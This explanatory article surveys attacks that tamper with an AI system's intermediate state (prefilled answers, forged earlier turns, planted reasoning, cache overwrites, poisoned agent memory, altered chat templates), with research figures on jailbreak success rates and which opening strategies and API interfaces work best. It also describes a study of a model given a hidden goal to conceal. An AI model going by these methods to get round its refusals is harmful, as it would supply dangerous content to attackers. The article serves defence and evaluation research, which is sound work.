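# Attacks that tamper with the intermediate states of AI inference

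## What is an intermediate state, and what is tampering?

Most generative AI systems build an output over many steps. A chatbot writes its reply one word or word fragment at a time, an image generator cleans up random noise over many passes, and a software agent acts, reads the result and acts again. Each step starts from an intermediate state, which is everything the system carries over from earlier steps. State tampering means altering or replacing this state partway through, so that later steps continue from the attacker's version.

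The attack matters because some safeguards act mainly early in a run. A chatbot that refuses a dangerous request usually does so in its first few words, so an attacker who can write those words for it may avoid the refusal.

One line of notation covers all the cases. Let x stand for the request, sₜ for the state after step t, and F for the whole procedure that takes a step, meaning the model and the software that runs it. An ordinary run draws each new state at random from a distribution that depends on the current state and the request:

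sₜ₊₁ ~ F(sₜ, x)

At some step k the attacker puts s′ₖ where sₖ should be, and the system goes on as before:

sₖ₊₁ ~ F(s′ₖ, x)

The request and F are unchanged. The formula doesn't record where a state came from, so F treats a forged state exactly like one it produced, unless someone has added a check. A defender can try to stop attackers from writing to s, or try to build an F that recovers from a bad state.

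### Four kinds of state

A language model works on tokens, chunks of text about as long as a short word. It uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it and repeats. Hugging Face's developer guide *Chat templates* explains that models do only this, with or without chat training. The state is the text so far. A server usually also keeps an attention cache, which stores results computed for earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them.

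Chat software adds the structure of a conversation by giving each message a role: user, assistant (the model) or system (standing instructions from whoever runs the service). A program called the chat template then joins the messages into one long sequence, with special tokens marking where each begins. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* that the model has no built-in way to tell who is speaking. The assistant turn, which counts as the model's own words, is whatever follows the assistant marker.

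A prefill is text that someone other than the model places at the start of the model's turn. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026) defines the attack as one in which the attacker fixes the first k tokens of the answer, and the model draws token k+1 given the request and those k tokens. Developers also use prefilling for convenience. In an example from Hugging Face, a developer who wants structured data writes the first few characters of the data record, and the model fills in the rest instead of writing about it.

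Whole earlier turns can be tampered with in the same way. Many services run a stateless API, which doesn't store the conversation, so the customer's software sends the full history with every request. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tells developers that the earlier assistant messages don't need to have come from Claude.

*Sleight of Word Benchmark* (Cetoli, 2026) tested what happens when someone edits a model's text as it is being written. In the experiment, 19 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, answered simple factual questions. Each time a model wrote "the", the software replaced it with an unrelated word such as "scarf" and let the model continue. Depending on the model, 62–97% of replies became incoherent, repetitive or preoccupied with the odd word, though 12–48% still gave the right answer. Fewer than 0.1% of replies mentioned that a word had been swapped.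 One reply that remarked on "scarf" explained it as the model's own attempt to be playful. The largest model had about 72 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the strongest systems.

The second kind of state is the reasoning trace, the text that a reasoning model writes for itself before its visible answer. The answer depends on the trace, so a sentence planted there can affect everything after it. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) compared this with two other ways of tampering with the assistant's side of a conversation, on questions as trivial as whether the model prefers indie games or blockbusters. For a model that reliably picks indie games, they would plant half-finished reasoning that leaned towards blockbusters, the first 25 or so words of an answer praising blockbusters, or a complete earlier turn that chose them.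 When asked whether all the text was its own, Claude Opus 4.5 denied writing 9–35% of the insertions that went against its preference, depending on the method, and never denied writing text that was its own. More forceful questioning raised the figure for planted reasoning to 95%. So F can sometimes detect a forgery, at least in recent models, though noticing one and declining to follow it turned out to be largely separate abilities.

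The third kind of intermediate state comes from denoising. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) defines a diffusion model as one that learns to reverse a process that gradually adds noise to data. The model generates an image by starting from noise and removing a little at each step, and the intermediate state is the partly denoised image. An attacker can find a useful state with a technique called inversion, which runs the process backwards from a finished image to a corresponding noise state. The attacker can then alter that state and denoise it again. Some language models similarly start from a row of blanks and fill them in over many steps, so their intermediate state is a partly completed text.

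Agents have the most varied intermediate state. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks published by the US standards institute NIST, describes an agent as using the model's output to carry out part of a task, then feeding the result back to the model as further context. The software that feeds the result back, called the harness, may also keep plans, notes and long-term memories. Suppose someone edits the notes to say that the user has already approved a payment. The agent would then take its next step as if the payment were approved, even though no one had sent the model an instruction.

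### How tampering differs from other attacks

State tampering can work with an ordinary prompt and an unaltered model. A malicious prompt, by contrast, changes x and leaves the system to produce its own states. Altering a model's weights, the numbers set by training, changes F. A backdoor also changes F, but the attacker plants it long before the run by adding training examples that teach the model to misbehave when a certain trigger appears in x.

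Two common terms apply across these distinctions. A jailbreak is any attack that gets a model to do what its safety training should prevent. A prompt injection mixes untrusted text into a trusted prompt so that the model treats that text as instructions. *Prefilling the Reasoning Channel* (Brůna, Bridges and Ek, 2026) adopts these definitions and notes that an injection can be used to carry out a jailbreak. A tampered state can also be used this way.

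The attacks also differ in how long the damage lasts. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) contrasts weight edits, which stay in the file and affect later runs, with input attacks, which supply content for a particular run. A tampered state lasts as long as the system keeps it, which may be seconds for a chat reply or months for an agent's memory.

Tampering with an intermediate state can be hard to distinguish from changing the input. NIST lists a technique called prefix injection, in which the attacker asks the model to begin its response with words of agreement. This changes only the input x, and the model can ignore the request. With a prefill, those words are already in the response when the model starts generating. The distinction is harder to see with a stateless API, because the forged history arrives inside the request. A workable test is whether the system treats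 the altered material as its own earlier work, regardless of how that material got there.

Internal activations, the numbers a model computes on its way to each token, are also hard to classify. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) uses "model tampering" for changes to either weights or activations. *TensorCommitments* (2026), a paper on checking that a server ran the computation it should have, groups both with changes to prompts. To decide whether a change to activations is state tampering, it helps to ask whether a later step will read the altered numbers. A later step will read them if the server has stored them in the attention cache. *Whose Narrative is it Anyway?* (2025) describes a clear example of state tampering, in which the attacker overwrites a block of the cache with one computed from a different prompt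 and leaves the visible prompt and the weights unchanged.

An attack by Fogel and colleagues is harder to classify. They altered the chat template bundled with a downloadable model so that the template inserted hidden instructions when a trigger phrase appeared. Average factual accuracy on triggered questions fell from 90% to 15%, though the weights and training data were unchanged. The inserted text enters the model's context at run time, as a forged state would. But the attacker changes the template once and every later run uses the altered version, so the attack is closer to a backdoor.

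Input and intermediate state are even harder to separate in agents. A web page with hidden instructions is untrusted input when the agent reads it, but those instructions become part of the agent's state once it copies them into its notes.

### Refusal training and a toy example

Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests by showing it examples of good refusals and rewarding it for answers that people or other models judge safe. Much of the effect is on the first few words of a reply. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) reports that Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small model from Meta, began 96.1% of its replies to 330 harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

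The researchers also used tampering to make replies safer. The version of the same model without safety training gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions. When they forced its replies to open with an apology and the start of a refusal, the figure fell to 2.1%, which made it look almost as safe as the version with safety training.

A toy model shows what follows if refusal happens mostly at the start. All the numbers here are invented. Suppose a model refuses a harmful request at its first word 98% of the time. If it does begin to comply, it breaks off with probability 2% at each sentence, and a complete answer takes ten sentences. The chance of a complete answer in a normal run is

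0.02 × 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.016,

or about 1.6%. Now let an attacker force the opening. The first factor disappears and what remains is 0.98¹⁰, about 82%. The attacker has multiplied the success rate by fifty without making the model any more compliant at any later sentence.

Extra training on the first word doesn't help against this attacker. If the model refused at the first word 99.9% of the time, normal runs would succeed less than 0.1% of the time, but forced runs would still succeed 82% of the time. The success of forced runs depends on the break-off rate. Raising that rate from 2% to 20% per sentence would cut forced success to 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%.

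The toy example is simpler than real models. It assumes that the break-off rate stays constant through the answer and that a model continues a forced opening just as it would continue one it had chosen. Wang and colleagues' tests, in which models disowned inserted text, give some reason to doubt the second assumption. The example also counts an answer that stops at sentence nine as a complete failure. Even at the higher break-off rate, though, about a third of forced runs would get through five sentences, which may be enough for some requests. Brůna and colleagues therefore counted partial successes separately. With one generic forced opening, DeepSeek V4 Flash, a Chinese open-weight model, complied fully with 19 of 100 harmful requests and broke off partway through another 22.

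### Attack success rate and repeated tries

The usual measure of such attacks is the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests for which the attack obtains an answer that a stated judge classifies as harmful. The judge may be a person, a list of refusal phrases to search for, or another model. As Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) stress in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, the rate counts requests, not individual attempts. If an attacker tries a request fifty times and one answer is judged harmful, that request counts as a success.

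This makes the number of tries very important. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K tries is

1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

If each try has a 20% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in five independent tries is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. At 1% per try, 392 tries give a 98% chance. Chouldechova and colleagues criticise a real comparison in which one attack scored 89% with 392 answers per request and the other scored 31% with a single answer. Because the number of answers differed so much, the gap is weak evidence about which attack is better. In the toy example, repeating the request about 104 times without tampering would match the 82% success rate of a single forced opening.

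Simple repetition does work on some real models. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unmodified requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat 50 times each, at a setting that makes its choice of words unusually random, and got at least one passing answer for 83% of them. (Some of the requests in that set are hardly harmful, as they point out themselves.)

The formula assumes that tries are independent and that p is the same for every request. But a measured rate of 20% could also mean that one request in five always works and the rest never do, in which case trying each request five times would still succeed for only 20% of them.

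Repetition also gives the judge more chances to be wrong. If its errors are independent, a judge that mistakenly passes 1% of harmless answers will pass at least one of 100 harmless answers about 63% of the time. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sampled 100 answers to each of 50 unmodified harmful requests. They measured a success rate of 100% with a search for refusal phrases, 80% with a trained classifier, 50% with a language model applying a stricter rubric, and about 42% with their own informal reading. Some answers that passed were incoherent text that happened to contain words from the request.

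Attackers can vary an attack as well as repeat it, and different versions often work on different requests. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) proposes reporting the share of requests on which at least one version succeeds, alongside the success rate of the best single version. Struppek and colleagues report both figures for prefills, using 23 strategies with five variants of each. They also try the plain request 115 times, since extra tries alone can raise the success rate. With that many tries and no prefill, one version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 produced a harmful answer to 83% of requests.

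## Who can write to an intermediate state?

Someone who uses a chatbot through its website normally controls only their own messages, because the company's servers store the conversation and the model writes every word of its replies. Tampering with an intermediate state requires more access, but many people have it, including every developer who builds on a stateless API. The table lists six kinds of attacker. The first five are ordered from most to least access, and the sixth is an insider, whose access depends on their job.

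| Attacker | Can read | Can write | Could also |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone running an open-weight model | Everything, including the weights, the reasoning trace and the attention cache | Any part of the state, at any step | Retrain the model or edit its weights |
| API customer whose provider accepts prefills | The model's answers, and sometimes its reasoning | The start of the next answer, and all earlier turns | Try any prompt, as often as the budget allows |
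| API customer who sends back the history | The model's answers, and sometimes its reasoning | Earlier turns, including the model's, but not the start of the next answer | Try any prompt, as often as the budget allows |
| Outsider whose text reaches an agent's storage or a shared transcript | Often nothing, sometimes the transcript | Text that the agent copies into its notes, or the transcript itself | Hide instructions in web pages or emails |
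| Another customer of the same server | Their own answers, and how long they took | Nothing, unless a fault in the server mixes up customers' data | Send ordinary requests |
| Insider, or someone who has taken over the harness | Whatever the harness handles | The model's context, tool results, notes and memories | Steal data, or run the agent's tools directly |

The outsider depends on someone else's software to carry text into the state. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5 migration guide* mentions services that keep several customers' conversations in one store and replay them later. An attacker who could edit that store could change the record of what Claude had told a customer. Unless a check caught the edit, Claude would continue from the altered version when the customer returned.

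An attacker who controls the harness can often do the damage directly, for instance by making the agent's tools send out a file. Editing the agent's notes is more useful to an attacker who needs the model's skill or wants the result to look like the model's mistake.

### Why the customer holds the conversation

With a stateless API, the model retains nothing between requests, so the customer keeps the history. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the customer sends Claude the standing instructions, the available tools, the earlier messages and the model's earlier reasoning with every new message. Anthropic encrypts the reasoning, so the customer can store and return it but not read it. The customer can read and rewrite everything else.

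Developers have good reasons to rewrite a conversation's history. An agent that works for hours eventually produces more text than the model can take in, so many harnesses replace the oldest turns with a summary. Some insert reminders, or add and remove tools partway through a task. A developer may also hand a conversation from one model to another, which then continues from text it didn't write. A provider that rejects altered histories has to offer another way to do these things.

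Anthropic has started to do both. Its newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, reject an edited history if it comes with encrypted reasoning from a turn after the edit. Developers can instead have the server discard that reasoning and accept the edits.

The provider could also store the conversation. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) announced a test version of this, called message threads, on 2 November. Each request then contains only the new messages, so requests are smaller and replies start sooner. A thread expires five minutes after its last request. But threads are optional, so an attacker can still send the full history.

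### What prefilling is for

Prefilling lets a developer control how an answer begins. It can fix the output format, and it can also keep a model in role. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* suggested starting the answer with the character's name for this second purpose. In another of its examples, the user asks for Claude's favourite colour, and the prefill already gives green as the answer, so Claude only has to supply a reason.

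A prefill can also resume an answer cut off by a dropped connection. The developer sends back the unfinished text, and the model continues from there. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* adds that developers used prefills to repeat reminders in long conversations and to get around unnecessary refusals. Getting around a justified refusal takes the same method, applied to a different request.

Researchers use prefills to find out what a model may be hiding. A model that lies when asked directly might reveal more if its answer already begins with an admission. In *SPILLING THE BEANS*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) tested a related method on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. They gave it an ordinary task, such as booking flights for conference visitors, and a goal to keep confidential, such as using only American Airlines even when this cost far more. They then inserted a confession into one of its earlier turns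 and questioned it.

A model under pressure to confess may invent details, so Li and colleagues counted a detail of the secret goal only if it appeared in at least five of ten repetitions. The planted confession recovered no details in any of the four tasks. When they instead trained the model to admit simple factual mistakes, questioning it recovered 28–100% of the details, depending on the task.

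Li and colleagues consider prefilling the current answer a stronger method than planting an earlier turn, but OpenAI's API didn't allow prefilling. If they are right, customers who can only edit the history are less able to manipulate the model than those who can prefill. Their experiment measured confessions, though, and the comparison could differ for harmful requests.

### Which services accept prefills

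Anthropic stopped accepting prefills with Claude Opus 4.6, which it released on 5 February 2026. Its models since then return an error if the last message in a request belongs to the assistant. Anthropic says models are now capable enough, and follow instructions well enough, that most prefills are unnecessary. It gives no safety reason, but the change also stops ordinary customers from using prefills to attack these models.

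Of the models that Anthropic's prompting guide lists as current, only Claude Haiku 4.5 predates the change. It accepts a prefill only when its reasoning is off. Anthropic notes that its successor, Haiku 5.5, rejects prefills whether reasoning is on or off.

Anthropic recommends replacing prefills with a setting that makes answers follow a given format, and with plain instructions for most other purposes. A developer who wants to resume an interrupted answer now quotes the unfinished text in a user message and asks Claude to continue. The text is then part of the input instead of the intermediate state, so Claude can decline to continue it.

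The rule covers only the final message, so Anthropic still lets customers add assistant messages elsewhere in a conversation. Customers can invent a turn in which Claude agreed to something, though they can't write the first words of Claude's next answer.

Some companies that resell access to Claude return the same error, which has caused confusion. In *FMAPI Anthropic endpoint rejects requests with trailing assistant message*, posted on a forum run by the data company Databricks, cormierjohn reported the error for Claude Opus 4.7 and assumed that Anthropic itself still accepted such requests. A Databricks employee agreed and suggested sending them to Anthropic directly. According to Anthropic's documentation, that would fail too, because Opus 4.7 came after the change.

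Software can also send a prefill by accident. In *Bug*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user of the coding tool Antigravity described sessions with Claude that ran normally at first, then crashed with this error. The user suspected that the tool had mistakenly put an assistant message last.

OpenAI's API didn't support prefilled answers when Li and colleagues did their experiments in 2025. Anthropic's did, but a later change stopped outside auditors from using this method on its models.

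No provider can block prefills for everyone who uses an open-weight model. A company that hosts the model can reject prefills from its customers, but those customers can download it and write whatever they like in the model's turn.

### Should a defence have to stop this attacker?

Researchers who design defences disagree about whether to include prefilling in their threat model, which specifies the attackers that a defence has to handle.

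In *SHALLOWDEFEND*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) defend against attacks that spread a harmful request over several innocent-looking messages, but not against prefilling. They trained two small open-weight models to assess the user's intention before each reply, write down a decision to comply or refuse, and then answer. To test how deep the protection went, they forced the written decision to be a refusal and inserted the first few tokens of a harmful answer after it.

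Without the training, a handful of tokens undid most of the protection. With it, Llama-3.1-8B's protection faded gradually as the prefill grew longer, while Qwen3-8B gained little from the training. Ma and colleagues accept that their defence fails against an attacker who can write arbitrarily far into the model's turn. They write that such an attacker "lies outside our threat model", which covers only people who control the user's messages.

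In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026) trained models to refuse through several independent internal mechanisms, so that an attack that disables one leaves others working. They call prefilling "a different threat model" from the prompt-based attacks they aimed to stop, but they also tested it. For each harmful request, they forced the first 5 to 25 tokens of a compliant answer and used a trained classifier to judge the result.

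Averaged over five models, the attack success rate fell from 49.6% to 21.7%, but the results varied widely. Three of the models stayed at or below 5.5%, while Llama3-8B, the most vulnerable to prefilling, gave harmful answers to 83.5–87.5% of requests. The same version of Llama3-8B had been the most resistant of the five to six prompt-based attacks, which had an average success rate of just 0.5% against it.

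One can reasonably argue for leaving prefilling out. Visitors to a chat website can't write in the model's turn, and a provider can stop its API customers from doing so with a simple check on the last message. Training a model against something the server can block may seem wasteful.

But the check works only where one company controls the server. Both papers tested open-weight models, and anyone who downloads one can prefill it. Struppek and colleagues focused on these attackers. A threat model limited to the user's messages also leaves out customers of a stateless API, who can rewrite the assistant's earlier turns even if the provider rejects prefills.

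Prefill tests can be informative even for a service that blocks prefills. Ma and colleagues argue that an attacker can use a long conversation to steer the model until a compliant opening is the natural continuation. The model then writes the opening that a prefill would have supplied. A high success rate under prefilling therefore suggests that the model could keep complying if a prompt-based attack gets it to start.

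The right scope depends on how people will use the model. A company can reasonably rely on its server to block prefilling if it offers the model only through its own chat website, but not if it publishes the weights or its API accepts prefills.

### Why tamper with the state if you can edit the weights?

A common objection is that the most powerful attacker in the table doesn't need state tampering. Someone who runs an open-weight model can suppress its refusals directly. Coalson and Hong did this to the original Llama3-8B by removing a single pattern linked to refusal from its internal activations. The share of requests that got harmful answers rose from 2.5% to 92–93%, depending on how they identified the pattern, so a forced opening could add little.

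The objection is mostly right for this attacker. Typing a sentence is easier than altering a model, but people who can't alter a model themselves can download a copy that someone else has altered.

The objection doesn't apply to attackers who have no access to the weights. A customer of a company that hosts an open-weight model may be able to prefill it but not retrain it. An employee who maintains an agent's memory store may have no access to the model. That employee could target one user's agent, whereas altered weights would affect everyone who used the model and would probably be easier to notice.

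Auditors have their own reason to use a prefill instead of changing the weights. A prefill leaves the model unchanged, so any behavior it elicits comes from the model people will use. Li and colleagues instead trained GPT-4.1 to admit mistakes, so the model they then questioned was no longer the one they had started with.

Even an operator with full control may sometimes do better with a prefill, which forces the first few words of the model's answer. After Coalson and Hong trained Llama3-8B to refuse through several mechanisms, removing a pattern linked to refusal produced harmful answers to at most 17% of requests, while prefills still worked on more than 80%. The operator could try retraining the model instead, but a prefill would take much less effort.

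## How often does a forced opening get past refusal?

Prefilling changes the point at which a model starts choosing its own words. If the attacker fixes the first k tokens of the answer as ŷ₁, …, ŷₖ, the model M makes its first draw at position k+1, from its usual distribution P_M over possible next tokens:

yₖ₊₁ ~ P_M(· | x, ŷ₁, …, ŷₖ)

Here x is the request, and the forced tokens are the forged state s′ₖ. Every later token follows in the ordinary way.

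As in the toy example, a high refusal rate at the first word doesn't help against this attacker. Protection depends on how often the model still refuses after the forced opening, which researchers have to measure.

### The first tests

Vega, Chaudhary and colleagues (2023), in *Bypassing the Safety Training of Open-Source LLMs with Priming Attacks*, tried two kinds of opening on the open-weight chat model families Llama-2 and Vicuna. One was a sentence agreeing to the request. The other continued with the first few words of the requested content and stopped mid-sentence, because they expected that a model would rarely refuse after that point. A small language model without safety training wrote each opening in about a second, whereas attacks that search for a working prompt by optimisation could take an hour or two per request.

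One of the researchers read Llama-2-7B's answers to the 485 test requests and judged that the model complied with 0.4% of the plain requests, 35% of those with the agreeing sentence and 91% of those with the unfinished one. Llama Guard, a classifier for harmful text, classified only 66% of the answers in the last group as harmful, apparently because it often labeled answers containing an apology as safe. With Vicuna, both openings succeeded about 85% of the time. Vega and colleagues found that some of the successful answers were very general or possibly wrong.

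*Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, 2024) tested five Claude models, including Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, through Anthropic's API, which accepted prefills at the time. The researchers combined a prefill with a carefully written prompt and reported success on all 50 test requests for each model. An answer counted as a success only if GPT-4 gave it the top score, but when the researchers read the answers, they found that GPT-4 had wrongly passed several from Claude 2.1. The 100% figures are for the prompt and the prefill together, so they don't show how much the prefill contributed.

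### A test of 50 models

The broadest evidence comes from a February 2026 study by Struppek and colleagues at FAR.AI, a non-profit research institute. They tested 50 open-weight models from six developers. Their main test set, ClearHarm, contains 179 requests and focuses on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

Each of their 23 strategies is a type of opening: some agree to the request, some begin to fulfil it, some claim permission from an authority and some scramble the text. For 20 of the strategies, a downloadable version of Google's Gemma 3 with its refusals removed wrote five variants for each request. This can give an attacker more than asking Gemma the harmful question directly, because Gemma has only 27 billion parameters and some of the target models have several hundred billion. Gemma writes just a sentence or so, and the larger model supplies the knowledge for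 the answer.

Two other models judged the answers without seeing the prefills. One scored how much an answer would help someone do harm, from 0 to 5, and the other classified it as harmful or not. An answer counted only if the first model scored it at least 4 and the second classified it as harmful.

They then calculated two success rates. Let S(r, a) be 1 if at least one of the five variants of strategy a works on request r, and 0 otherwise. With R requests,

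best single strategy = maxₐ (1/R) Σᵣ S(r, a)

all strategies = (1/R) Σᵣ maxₐ S(r, a)

The first rate applies to an attacker who uses the same strategy for every request, with five tries at each, while the second applies to an attacker who has all 115 openings and needs only one to work.

As a baseline, the researchers split the 115 answers to each plain request into 23 groups of five and reported both the best group and the total. (*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026), which reuses the 23 strategies to test defences, instead subtracts the compliance rate without a prefill from the rate with one.) The table gives the results for six large models.

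| Model | Plain request, best group of 5 tries | Plain request, 115 tries | Best single strategy, 5 tries | All strategies, 115 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 54% | 83% | 96% | 99% |
| GLM-4.7 | 16% | 16% | 74% | 96% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, reasoning skipped | 15% | 30% | 91% | 100% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 8% | 9% | 92% | 100% |
| Qwen3-Next Instruct | 6% | 7% | 87% | 97% |
| Qwen3-Next Thinking | 0.6% | 0.6% | 32% | 75% |

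For most of these models, repeated tries explain little of the effect. Kimi-K2-Thinking gave a harmful answer to 9% of requests within 115 tries without a forced opening, but to 92% within five tries using the best forced opening strategy. DeepSeek-R1 is the exception, since repeated tries without a forced opening work on most requests.

All 50 models were vulnerable, but 13 of them are base models, which haven't had the usual training to act as a chatbot and refuse harmful requests. Given 115 tries without a forced opening, these gave harmful answers to 70–98% of requests, so there was little refusal to bypass. Among the other 37, the lowest success rate with all strategies was still 70%, for a small reasoning model with 4 billion parameters.

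The pattern also held on StrongREJECT, a set of 313 requests on subjects such as disinformation, hate and non-violent crime. The best single strategy succeeded on 67–86% of these requests for five of the six models in the table, and on 42% for Qwen3-Next Thinking.

### Agreement is a weak opening

The obvious prefill, a general statement that the model is happy to help, was among the worst, succeeding on an average of 20% of requests across the six models. Prefills that agreed to the specific request succeeded on 47%. The best strategy, at 74%, imitated an internal system message telling the model to comply. A made-up scholarly reference on the subject and an opening that announced step-by-step instructions were next, at about 67% each. Strategies that reversed words, broke them up with punctuation or inserted emojis did badly.

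A test that uses only a generic opening can make a model look much safer than it is. The most effective opening also varies by model. Switching to another language worked well on GPT-OSS and Kimi-K2-Thinking, but not on every model. A developer who trains a model to resist one popular opening may leave it vulnerable to others.

### Larger models are no safer

Larger models in Meta's Llama 3 family refused plain requests more reliably. In the best group of five tries, the 1-billion-parameter model gave harmful answers to 64% of requests and the 405-billion-parameter model to 24%. With the best prefill strategy, the figures were 87% and 91%, so the larger model was no longer safer. In one family of Qwen reasoning models, larger versions were more vulnerable. The attack success rate with all strategies rose from 70% at 4 billion parameters to 84% at 235 billion.

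Vega and colleagues had found the opposite for Llama-2. Their unfinished sentences worked on 66% of requests for the 7-billion-parameter version and 51% for the 13-billion-parameter one, as measured with Llama Guard. That comparison covers only two sizes of one older model and a single type of opening. The FAR.AI results cover many more sizes and suggest that a developer can't count on scale to solve the problem.

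### Where the reasoning comes in

With a reasoning model, the attacker can choose where to put the prefill. Struppek and colleagues normally put it at the start of the reasoning. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, this worked on only 25% of requests, even when they tried all 115 openings. The model usually wrote that the request was not allowed, then refused.

They then marked the reasoning as finished before it had begun and put the prefill in the visible answer instead. Success rose to 100% for the larger model and 99% for the smaller GPT-OSS-20B. Even without any prefill, skipping the reasoning raised success in 115 plain tries from 0.6% to 30% for the larger model. Its refusals therefore seem to depend heavily on reasoning that anyone running the model can skip.

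Newer Qwen reasoning models largely ignored the marker and reasoned anyway. But after a successful prefill, they often wrote the harmful content in their reasoning and then refused in the visible answer, as did DeepSeek-R1, GLM-4.7 and Kimi-K2-Thinking. The researchers counted these cases as successful attacks because the reasoning typically contained well-organised instructions or computer code.

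People who run the model themselves can read its reasoning, so the later refusal doesn't stop them from getting harmful text that appears there. Customers of a service that hides the reasoning would see only the refusal, so the FAR.AI figures are probably too high for them. Without prefills, DeepSeek-R1's result fell from 83% to 14% when the researchers skipped the reasoning, which also suggests that much of the harmful text was in the reasoning.

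Mixed answers of this kind may also be hard to score. For Qwen3-Next Thinking, the best strategy's success rate would have been 88% according to the first judge alone and 97% according to the second, but it fell to 32% when both had to flag the same answer. For Qwen3-Next Instruct, which has no separate reasoning stage, the rates were 89%, 99% and 87%, so requiring agreement made little difference. Qwen3-Next Thinking is probably more robust than the other models, but the size of its lead depends considerably on the scoring rule.

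That lead also shrank when the researchers wrote an opening specifically for this model that imitated how it normally reasons about whether a request is harmful. Success rose from 32% to 55%, and to 84% when they also cut the reasoning short. A similar opening for GPT-OSS-120B worked on 92% of requests without skipping the model's reasoning. They wrote it after looking at how the model answered borderline requests outside the test set, and refined it little. An attacker who briefly studies one model can therefore do much better than the general strategies suggest.

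### Does the model get worse?

An attack is less of a threat if it makes a model comply but ruins its answers. To test whether prefills do this, Struppek and colleagues added prefills in the same styles to harmless mathematics problems from MATH-500. GPT-OSS-120B normally solved 96% of them. With its reasoning skipped, almost all the strategies lowered this by 10 to 54 percentage points. The imitation system message lowered it by 17 points and the made-up reference by 38.

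Most of that loss seems to come from skipping the reasoning. The opening written for GPT-OSS-120B left the reasoning in place and lowered the score by less than 5 points. It also produced longer harmful answers, averaging about 2,900 tokens compared with 1,750. The two Qwen3-Next models kept their reasoning ability under most strategies, and a few prefills slightly improved their scores. The strategies that did reduce it were mainly those that scrambled the text, which were poor attacks anyway.

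Many harmful requests need little reasoning. The requests in this study mostly ask for general information, so a model could answer them largely from memory. The results may not carry over to specialised questions, such as how to convert one compound into another under particular conditions, where skipping the reasoning could reduce the answer's usefulness to the attacker much more.

The researchers also didn't check whether the harmful answers were correct, which would have required experts in sensitive fields. They expect most to be right, since the same models are usually accurate on harmless questions. That is a reasonable guess, but the success rates measure only how helpful an answer looks to two automated judges. A manual check found a few errors in both directions in the judges' ratings, and the researchers don't think these change the overall trends.

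### Compared with removing refusals from the weights

For an attacker who can download the model, the main alternative to a prefill is abliteration, editing the weights to remove refusals. Struppek and colleagues compared prefills with three models that others had abliterated, using ClearHarm and five tries per request.

| Model | Refusals removed, 5 tries | Best prefill strategy, 5 tries | All prefill strategies, 115 tries |
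|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 98% | 91% | 100% |
| Qwen3-Next Instruct | 92% | 87% | 97% |
| Qwen3-Next Thinking | 78% | 32% | 75% |

They describe the two methods as roughly equal when the attacker has all the prefills. That is fair for an attacker with enough time, but it compares 115 tries with prefills to five with the edited models. When each method got five tries, editing the model worked better in all three cases, and by a wide margin for Qwen3-Next Thinking.

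The researchers also compared answer quality. For each request, they took the most helpful answer from each method, preferring longer ones, and had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 pick the better of the two on clarity, completeness and depth. It picked the prefilled answer in 87% of cases for GPT-OSS-120B, but the edited model's answer in 86% of cases for Qwen3-Next Instruct and 92% for Qwen3-Next Thinking. The prefilled answers again had an advantage because they were selected from a larger pool.

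Editing a model's weights can damage its general ability, and some edits do more damage than others. Different people edited the GPT-OSS and Qwen models, so the split result may partly reflect how well each of them did it. The researchers call this comparison preliminary.

*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reports a larger gap between prefilling and removing refusals on models with 1–2 billion parameters. Prefilling produced harmful answers to 20–30% of requests from the BeaverTails dataset, while removing refusals produced them for 68–93%. On the Qwen model, prefilling worked no better than the plain request. The prefilling rates are far below those from FAR.AI, which counts a success if any of five variants works and then selects the best of 23 strategies.

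Combining the two methods can work better than using either alone. On a version of Llama with an added safeguard called SEAM, prefilling succeeded on 17% of requests, removing refusals succeeded on 23%, and using both succeeded on 75%.

### Tests on newer models

DeepSeek released V4 Flash in April 2026, two months after the FAR.AI study. Brůna and colleagues tested it on 100 harmful requests with one try each. Without a forced opening, it complied with none of them. An opening that referred to the specific request got full compliance on 56%, compared with 19% for a generic one, and only 2% of answers broke off partway. FAR.AI found the same gap between generic and specific openings. The 56% comes from a single opening and a different set of requests, so it isn't directly comparable with FAR.AI's best results.

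DeepSeek V4 Flash was also the judge, so it graded its own answers. One of the researchers rescored 100 answers from a related attack on the same model and agreed with the automatic score on 92.

The same experiment included two models whose weights are not public. Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview complied with 78% of requests after the generic opening and 83% after the specific one. Google's own interface for Gemini 3 didn't accept prefills, but a second, OpenAI-compatible interface still did, so a provider that wants to block prefills has to check every interface to the model.

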